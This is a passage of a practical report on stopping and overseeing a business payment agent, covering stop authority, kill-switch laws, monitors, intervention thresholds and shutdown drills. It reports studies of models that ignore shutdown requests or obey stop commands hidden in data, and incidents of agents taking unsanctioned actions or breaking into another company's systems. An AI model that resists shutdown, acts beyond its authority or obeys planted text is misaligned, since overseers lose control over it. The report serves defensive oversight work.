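The company may decide not to restart the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to consider alternatives for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. These alternatives may be less risky than an agent. Perez recommends keeping fallbacks that don't depend on AI. If staff can still pay a supplier by hand in five minutes, they can make 50 payments a day in about four hours, so the company doesn't have to rush the restart.

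### Who may stop what

Perez's theory of stopping covers what people can interrupt, who may stop what, what evidence justifies stopping, and whose knowledge counts. Before the June order, nobody had settled what evidence would justify a stop. The government cited the bypass but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

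A company can answer the questions for its own agents in advance. These answers might suit the payment agent.

| Stop | Who may order it | Evidence needed | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | Anyone in accounts | A doubt | The clerk, after phoning the supplier |
| Pause all payments | Any clerk, or a monitor automatically | One credible alert | The accounts manager |
| Pause the agent | Any clerk or the on-call engineer | An action nobody can explain | The accounts manager |
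| Revoke its credentials | The on-call engineer | Signs that it is working outside its task | The engineer and the accounts manager together |
| Stop every agent in the company | The head of IT or a named deputy | Signs that the problem has spread | The finance director |

Larger stops need stronger evidence because they cost more when they turn out to be unnecessary. A stop is worth making when:

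*probability of harm × loss the stop would prevent > cost of stopping*

If pausing all payments for an hour costs £50 in staff time and late fees, and could prevent a £24,000 loss, it is worth doing even if the chance of fraud is only about one in 480. A monitor that raised 130 false alarms a month and caught one real fraud would easily be worth using, since pausing after all 131 alerts would cost £6,550. Stopping every agent for a day might cost £6,000, so the chance of fraud would have to be above 25% to justify it for the same loss. The calculation leaves out the effect on staff, who may start ignoring a monitor that pauses their work six times a day.

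The people who know how to stop an agent often don't know what stopping it will affect. The Gulf News article describes this gap between technical teams and business and risk teams, and recommends that they agree before an incident on who can stop an agent and who approves the restart. In the supplier case, the engineer knows which credentials the agent holds, but the clerk knows which suppliers will stop deliveries if they are paid late.

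People outside the organisation may be the first to notice a problem. If the supplier phones to say that it never changed its bank details, the accounts team should hold the payments at once, even though the caller isn't a user of the system. Outsiders therefore need to know whom to call. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to make it as easy as possible for others to trace an agent's activity back to the organisation running it. This would have helped Hugging Face in July, when agents it couldn't identify were attacking it.

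It is harder to settle who has the authority to stop an agent when it is part of software that another company runs. IT Brew asks whether that decision belongs to the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. The customer can usually revoke the credentials it issued, but the vendor may be the only one able to end the process, so the contract should include an emergency contact and a response time.

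### Staff who hesitate to intervene

A clerk who has permission to stop the agent may still not do so. Herrmann (2026) writes in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people avoid emergency stops because an interruption can be costly and restarting takes time. Instead, they let the process run or find an unofficial workaround.

Herrmann proposes temporary interventions as a third option. His example is the system in lorries that brakes automatically to prevent collisions. It can brake unnecessarily when cars joining a motorway cut in close ahead, so some drivers switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann would give them a button that suspends the system for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so.

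A pause that expires by itself would suit many everyday stops of the payment agent, such as half an hour while the accounts team corrects a batch of invoices. It would be dangerous for suspected fraud, because the money would leave when the timer ran out, so a hold on a suspicious payment should last until somebody decides whether to release it.

Herrmann also argues that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's output only if their organisation protects or encourages that decision. A company that takes this seriously can't penalise a clerk for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. If her bonus depends on paying invoices on time, for instance, the company should not count the hours when she had paused the agent. Colleagues and supervisors should also recognise that she was right to intervene given the evidence she had.

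He wants staff to record why they intervened, so that the organisation can review the reasons. If clerks pause the agent at the end of every month for the same reason, somebody should change how the agent works.

The argument is plausible and fits the evidence about pilots who continue unstable approaches, but it is untested. Herrmann derived his categories of intervention by analysis rather than experiment, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of the kind he describes. He adds that laboratory studies are difficult because the problems are rare and hard to reproduce.

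### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez examined about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each incident, following a protocol he had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents he retained, roughly 80% involved no stop.

He also looked at what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible. It was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents. A company with a new agent should therefore check that its stop works before it spends much time on the wording of its policy, though it will need both a working stop and a policy.

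The 80% isn't the failure rate of stop buttons, because a system that somebody stops before it does any harm seldom becomes an incident, so a collection of incidents will contain too few successful stops. Some published accounts probably also leave out a stop that happened. Using two models guards against the quirks of either one, but they may share mistakes, particularly when judging whether a stop would have been possible. The incidents cover AI of every kind, including systems that only produce text or images, so the share for business agents could be quite different.

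### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires a stop button that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that requirements like this rarely specify how to handle a system that evades the stop, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent that only pays suppliers probably falls outside the high-risk categories, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

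The NCSC's interim advice is more practical but isn't binding. The NCSC published it on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, and is still preparing the formal guidance that will replace it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC says organisations should be able to halt an agent's activity immediately, name who is responsible for its operations and monitor higher-risk work in real time. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in a separate statement that organisations need clear plans for responding to the unexpected, and that detecting an incident afterwards won't be enough.

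The Singapore Consensus lists interruptibility as the eighth of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Bengio and colleagues describe the main report as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, so it creates no legal duty. They say the practices behind the ten principles are at considerably different stages of maturity, and that responsibility is spread across developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. A company that rents its model and its servers therefore needs to find out what each supplier can stop.

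US federal law doesn't yet require any of this. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to IT Brew, the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them, and a Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". Perez, writing on 4 October, found that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI, and that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but don't give anyone the power to interrupt a system. California's governor has asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs and on independent checks that they work, according to Gulf News.

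If Congress passes the Kill Switch Act, it will apply only to the companies that build the most powerful systems. A business that uses one of their models to pay suppliers would still have to build its own way to stop the agent. The business is in a better position to do this, because a developer could halt the model for every customer at once but couldn't cancel three payments in the queue at one customer's bank.

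## Choosing, combining and testing the controls

Most of the payment agent's 2,000 daily calls only read data, and a control does little against an error it can't detect. If a company put an approval request, a rule and a model judge in front of every call, most of that effort would be wasted.

| | Approval checkpoint | Policy layer | Semantic-level control |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before an action or plan goes ahead | Before every call | Before a call, or across many calls |
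| Unit | A call, a batch, a plan or a session | A class of actions | A plan or a task |
| Errors it catches | Those a reviewer can recognise from the request | Those a rule-writer foresaw and the harness can observe | Unforeseen ones that conflict with the stated task |
| Errors it misses | Plausible requests, and anything a tired reviewer approves | New kinds of error | Errors that fit a vaguely worded task |
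| Delay | Minutes to days | Milliseconds, plus any hold | Usually seconds, plus any hold |
| Human effort | An answer to each request | Writing and updating rules | Writing the task record and answering flags |
| Infrastructure | Saved state, evidence and named reviewers | An enforcement point and reliable facts | Most of that, plus a trace and a task record people can amend |

Combining controls helps most when they rely on different evidence. A rule can check the company's list of confirmed accounts, a clerk can phone the supplier, and a judge can compare the action with the task record. If all three instead rely on the agent's summary of the email, one false sentence in that summary can get past all of them.

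### Choosing a control

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by their impact and reversibility. Low-risk actions run on their own, medium-risk ones run while an operator gets a notification, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. The tiers are a sensible start, but they don't account for whether a reviewer could recognise a bad request. A notification helps only if someone reads it before the commit point.

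A fuller procedure asks these questions in order:

1. Does the agent need to be able to do this? If not, remove the tool or the permission. Koch points out that a list of approved suppliers is much easier to enforce on an agent that has only purchasing tools and limited credentials.
2. Can someone notice the error and undo it before the commit point? If so, let the action run and check a sample later.
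3. If not, has anyone foreseen the error, and can the harness observe it in advance? If so, write a rule.
4. If no rule fits, would a reviewer recognise the error from evidence the company can show her? If so, ask for approval.
5. If she wouldn't, change the situation. The company can delay the commit point, cap the loss, find better evidence, or have a judge compare the action with the task record. If none of these is enough, a person should do the work.

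These questions are best asked about each error separately, because one action can go wrong in several ways. A payment might go to an unconfirmed account, which a rule can catch. It might also settle a convincing invoice for goods that never arrived. No rule about accounts would stop that payment, and the clerk couldn't recognise the problem from the invoice alone, but she could if the request also showed that the warehouse had no record of a delivery.

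Software and people can also divide the work on a single kind of error. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software decide the clear cases and send a person the ones where evidence is missing. They tested their monitor as a gate that blocked both clear violations and uncertain cases, using agents built on two small open-weight models. The gate cut the number of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 of 120 to six for one agent, and from 58 to seven for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. When part of the log was missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the completion rate for harmless runs to 76.7%, so it would have been better to ask a person about those cases.

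### Controls for the payment agent

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* acknowledges that transfers, deletions, permission changes and outside messages need different kinds of oversight, but recommends that designers explicitly assign one to each. For the payment agent, the assignments might look like this.

| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and messages | A log | Reading changes nothing while the contents stay inside the company |
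| Correct a supplier's postal address | None beforehand, with a weekly check of a sample | A second edit restores the old address |
| Change a supplier's phone number | Approval | The clerk uses the number to check bank details |
| Change bank details | Approval, after a phone call | An email can't prove who owns an account |
| Pay a confirmed account within the limits | Rules on the account, amount and invoice, then an hour in the staging area | The company can foresee these errors and the harness can observe them |
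| Make any other payment | Approval | No rule has cleared it |
| Email a supplier | A judge, which holds doubtful messages | Nobody can recall a sent email, and rules can't cover free text |
| Delete a record | No permission, but the agent can archive | The work doesn't require deletion |

These rules leave the clerk about 20 reviews a day, plus the occasional phone number, so she can phone suppliers without rushing.

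The judge that checks emails is probably the weakest of these controls. It might pass an email thanking the fraudster for the new bank details, but sending that email moves no money, so the company can accept a higher error rate for emails than for payments.

Over several months, the agent could still start to accept weaker evidence, and this time the clerk could too. Someone other than the clerk should compare a sample of approved changes with the written standard every month.

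Koch would have the company record seven items for each control: who acts, what they do, what the action affects, under which condition, what the control decides, what evidence it keeps and who is responsible. For a change to bank details, the condition is that staff have confirmed the account by phone, the evidence is a record of that call, and the accounts manager is responsible. An engineer can also use these items to work out what to test. In this case, the control should refuse the change if there was no call.

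### When interrupting makes results worse

A control that stops bad actions can also spoil work that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small "critic" model to predict during a task whether the agent would fail. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system intervened, up to three times per task. In some runs it undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, and in others it left the action in place and added a warning. All interventions were automated, so the results don't show how well a person would have done.

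The critic predicted failure well. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. The researchers tried four versions of the intervention, pairing each of the two responses with raw or adjusted probabilities. These are the success rates with no intervention and with whichever version did best.

| Tasks | Model | No intervention | Best version | Change in points |
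|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

On HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, the agents already answered most questions correctly, and no version of the intervention improved on that. MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 percentage points even with the least harmful version. It lost 30 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, though that test had only 30 tasks. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the agents failed more than 80% of the time, and Qwen-3-8B gained 2.8 points. That gain is close to the smallest the experiment could detect and is the best of four results, so it may overstate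 the benefit.

Nearly all the damage on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, on tasks the agent would otherwise have completed immediately. After one of its actions was undone, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and searched unnecessarily, which triggered more interventions. The critic's accuracy made little difference. With Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interventions at the same frequency as the critic's.

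More detailed warnings didn't reliably help either. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 50% of the time with the standard warning and 54% with a model-written explanation that fitted the situation, still below its 57% when undisturbed. With the same change, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 37% to 25%.

These interventions changed the agent's work to help it finish. Holding a payment in the staging area leaves the agent free to continue with other suppliers, so it probably disrupts less. The result is more worrying for controls that automatically redirect an agent mid-task.

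### The threshold for intervening

Vasudev and colleagues give a simple condition for when intervention helps. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without intervention. Intervention rescues a share *r* of those failures, and spoils a share *d* of the tasks that would have succeeded. The success rate therefore changes by:

*p × r − (1 − p) × d*

This is positive when *p × r* is greater than *d − p × d*. Adding *p × d* to both sides gives *p × (r + d) > d*, so intervention helps only if:

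*p > d / (r + d)*

In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. At those rates, the formula gives a net gain only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so a gain was expected, and undoing actions raised its success rate by 4.7 points.

Suppose the payment agent gets 5% of its tasks wrong, and a monitor rescues 40% of those and spoils 2% of the rest. The monitor helps only if the agent's failure rate is above 0.02 / 0.42, or 4.8%, so this agent is just over the threshold. In 1,000 tasks, the monitor rescues 20 of the 50 failures and spoils 19 of the 950 successes. The net gain is one task, or 0.1 percentage points, which is hardly worth the cost of running the monitor.

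That calculation counts a rescued task and a spoiled one as equally important. For the payment agent, a spoiled task usually means a late payment, while a failure can mean that the money has gone. If a failure costs £500 and a disruption costs £10, the monitor prevents £10,000 of losses over the same 1,000 tasks and causes £190 of disruption. When a failure costs *k* times as much as a disruption, the condition becomes:

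*p > d / (k × r + d)*

With *k* = 50, the threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.1%. The monitor is then worth using even if the agent gets only two tasks in 1,000 wrong.

If fraud is rarer, at one request in 1,320, a monitor with the same *r* and *d* is worthwhile only when a fraud costs at least 66 times as much as a disruption. A £24,000 loss is 480 times the cost of a £50 delay, so the case for intervening is still strong. It would be weaker if disruptions sometimes caused duplicate payments.

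Some methods for placing checkpoints ignore this difference. The model in *When Should Users Check?* places them to minimise the expected time to finish a task correctly, including the time to find a mistake and redo the work. This suits a travel booking that someone can correct before paying. For a payment agent, the model would place too few checks unless it also counted lost money.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating *p*, *r* and *d* by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. If the payment agent fails 5% of the time, 50 tasks would include only two or three failures, too few to estimate how many the monitor rescues. The company would have to create more failures, for instance by planting fraudulent emails.

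A test of the monitor should also run the same tasks twice without it, because an agent's results vary from run to run. On HotPotQA, always choosing the better of two ordinary runs would have raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 57% to 68%. A second attempt without any intervention would therefore have fixed about a quarter of its failures, and a careless tester would credit the monitor with those successes.

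### Stopping the agent at random steps

An engineer can test the stop on a copy of the system connected to a test bank. A script gives the agent a job as large as a real day's work and triggers the stop at a random moment. The logs of the test bank and the other receiving systems then show how long after the stop the last payment, email or edit went through.

Only 2.5% of the agent's calls release payments, so 100 random stops would land on a payment two or three times. The engineer should aim perhaps half the stops at payments and changes to bank details, and spread the rest over the day.

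The slowest stop time is the one to compare with the intervention window. Even if all 100 stops work, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, so a company that needs more certainty has to run more trials.

If the harness waits for a long call to finish before it stops, the engineer can split the call into smaller ones or make it cancellable. If payments go out after the harness has stopped, they were waiting in another system, and the stop has to reach that system too. If the stop works only when the model cooperates, the company has to move it into the harness.

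In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to a shutdown request. They cut off recorded coding sessions at random points, inserted the request and recorded the model's next response. The test covered seven models and 63,000 trials in total, and the models could ask the harness to verify that the request came from a trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of trials on three sets of sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

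When stop requests arrived as plain text that the model couldn't verify, Claude Fable 5's failures to stop on the command-line tasks rose from zero to 23%. Some models also obeyed stop requests that were unauthorised. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 trials when the researchers hid such a request in data it was reading. A company that wants the model to finish tidily should therefore give it a way to verify the request, or a fraudster could halt the payment run with a line of text in an invoice.

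Even with plain text, only 12% of responses failed to comply, compared with 77% of runs that carried on in Munirathinam's test of older models, though the two tests differ. Most of the models that failed to comply with plain text kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so a test has to check the agent's tool calls as well as its replies.

The failure rate also varied with when the stop came. On one set of tasks, it rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end. On the command-line tasks, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle. A company that tested its stop only at the start of a job could miss these later failures. Biyani and colleagues measured compliance but not how long a stop took, and they blocked the commands that the models proposed, so their results can't replace a test of the whole system.

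The same set-up can test whether an agent follows a change of instructions. *When Users Change Their Mind* tested six models this way on websites in five subject areas. For the payment agent, the engineer could add the clerk's instruction about unconfirmed bank details halfway through a run, then count the later payments that break it. If any do, the company should enforce the instruction with a rule.

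### Planting bad requests

To find out how many bad requests reviewers catch, someone outside the accounts team can add fake ones to the queue. The staging area should cancel these even if the reviewer approves them, so a test can't send money. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when.

Planting one request every second working day gives about 30 tests in three months. If the clerk catches 24 of them, her observed catch rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. A company that tests her only five times a year will learn very little about her catch rate.

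*Looks Fine to Me* reports a similar test with 36 programmers. Each had an agent write six small pieces of code, two of which contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The programmers resolved 28 of 71 defects. They spent 10.8 minutes on a task when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a company can't find out how well its reviewers are doing by asking them.

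Two other pieces of code had a defect that the checks exposed, which might have made people more careful afterwards. Participants resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after one of these, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but extra care after a visible failure seems to fade quickly. Planted requests are therefore probably better for measuring attention than for maintaining it.

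Participants also saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the next three. Practice could explain some of the increase, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort.

The company should look at which planted requests get through. If the clerk approves a change of bank details because the screen doesn't show the email, the screen needs to show more evidence. If she approves it with all the evidence on the screen, a better display is unlikely to fix the problem, and the company needs a rule or a phone call. If she catches most of the planted requests in the morning and few in the afternoon, she has too many requests to review.

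### Replaying past runs

The company can run a new monitor over a month of stored traces before letting it stop anything. The payment agent makes about 6,600 edits and payments in a month. If the monitor flags 66 of them and staff find that 65 were legitimate, the company can expect about three false alarms a day. If it flags 660, the clerk would spend an hour a day checking them at two minutes each, and would soon stop reading carefully. Staff should investigate each flag before counting it as a false alarm, since the month might include a fraud that nobody noticed.

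In Hossain and colleagues' test, the monitor raised false alerts at five of 120 harmless points and failed to classify two more. At that rate, the payment agent's 300 daily edits and payments would cause 12 or 13 false alerts a day. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves, so the rate could be very different on a company's own records.

A company can sometimes reduce false alarms without a better model. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's stated restrictions, false alerts tripled from five to 15. The monitor also caught only 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. So if the payment monitor flags too much, the company should first check whether the monitor has the task record and the list of confirmed accounts. Raising the alert threshold would also reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more fraud. The engineer should replay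 some known frauds after every adjustment to see how many the monitor still catches.

The company should also run the replay with one source of data missing, such as the mail log. If the monitor then raises no alerts, it is treating missing evidence as harmless, when it should instead report that it can't decide.

Replays can't show how the agent would have reacted to an interruption. If the monitor had held a payment at 10:05, the agent might have done everything differently afterwards. The company still needs a live trial with test accounts to find out how much good work the monitor spoils.

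### Rehearsing a full shutdown

A team can be unable to shut a system down even when its stop button passes every test, because a full shutdown involves several people and other companies' systems. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers agents under test, warns that saved instructions or shared memory can affect other agents after a stop, and that stopping one agent could trigger further activity.

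For the drill, an engineer connects a full-size copy of the payment system to test accounts and hides ten instructions in the places where pending work can sit. Three might be in the bank's queue, two in the outgoing mail, two in scheduled jobs, and three with a second agent that has already read the altered supplier record. The team then gets an unannounced alert and carries out the whole shutdown sequence without the usual on-call engineer.

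The company should measure how long it takes to stop new activity, how many of the ten instructions the team finds before they run, and whether the old credentials still work. Someone should check the outside systems' logs again the next day, because a scheduled job may not run until then.

If the team finds the queued payments but misses the scheduled jobs, the company needs a more complete list of the places where instructions can be queued or scheduled. If nobody knows who may revoke the credentials, the company has to name a deputy. If the team can stop the payment agent only by stopping every agent in the company, the task records are probably incomplete. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that gaps in these records make it harder to stop only the affected work. If an agent can edit the records or disable the shutdown controls, the company has to move them somewhere the agent has no write access.

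The drill should continue until the clerk has paid a supplier by hand and the accounts manager has approved a restart. If either of them can't do their part from the written procedure, the company should rewrite it and run the drill again. The company should also repeat the drill whenever it gives the agent a new tool, because the tool can add another place where an instruction waits.
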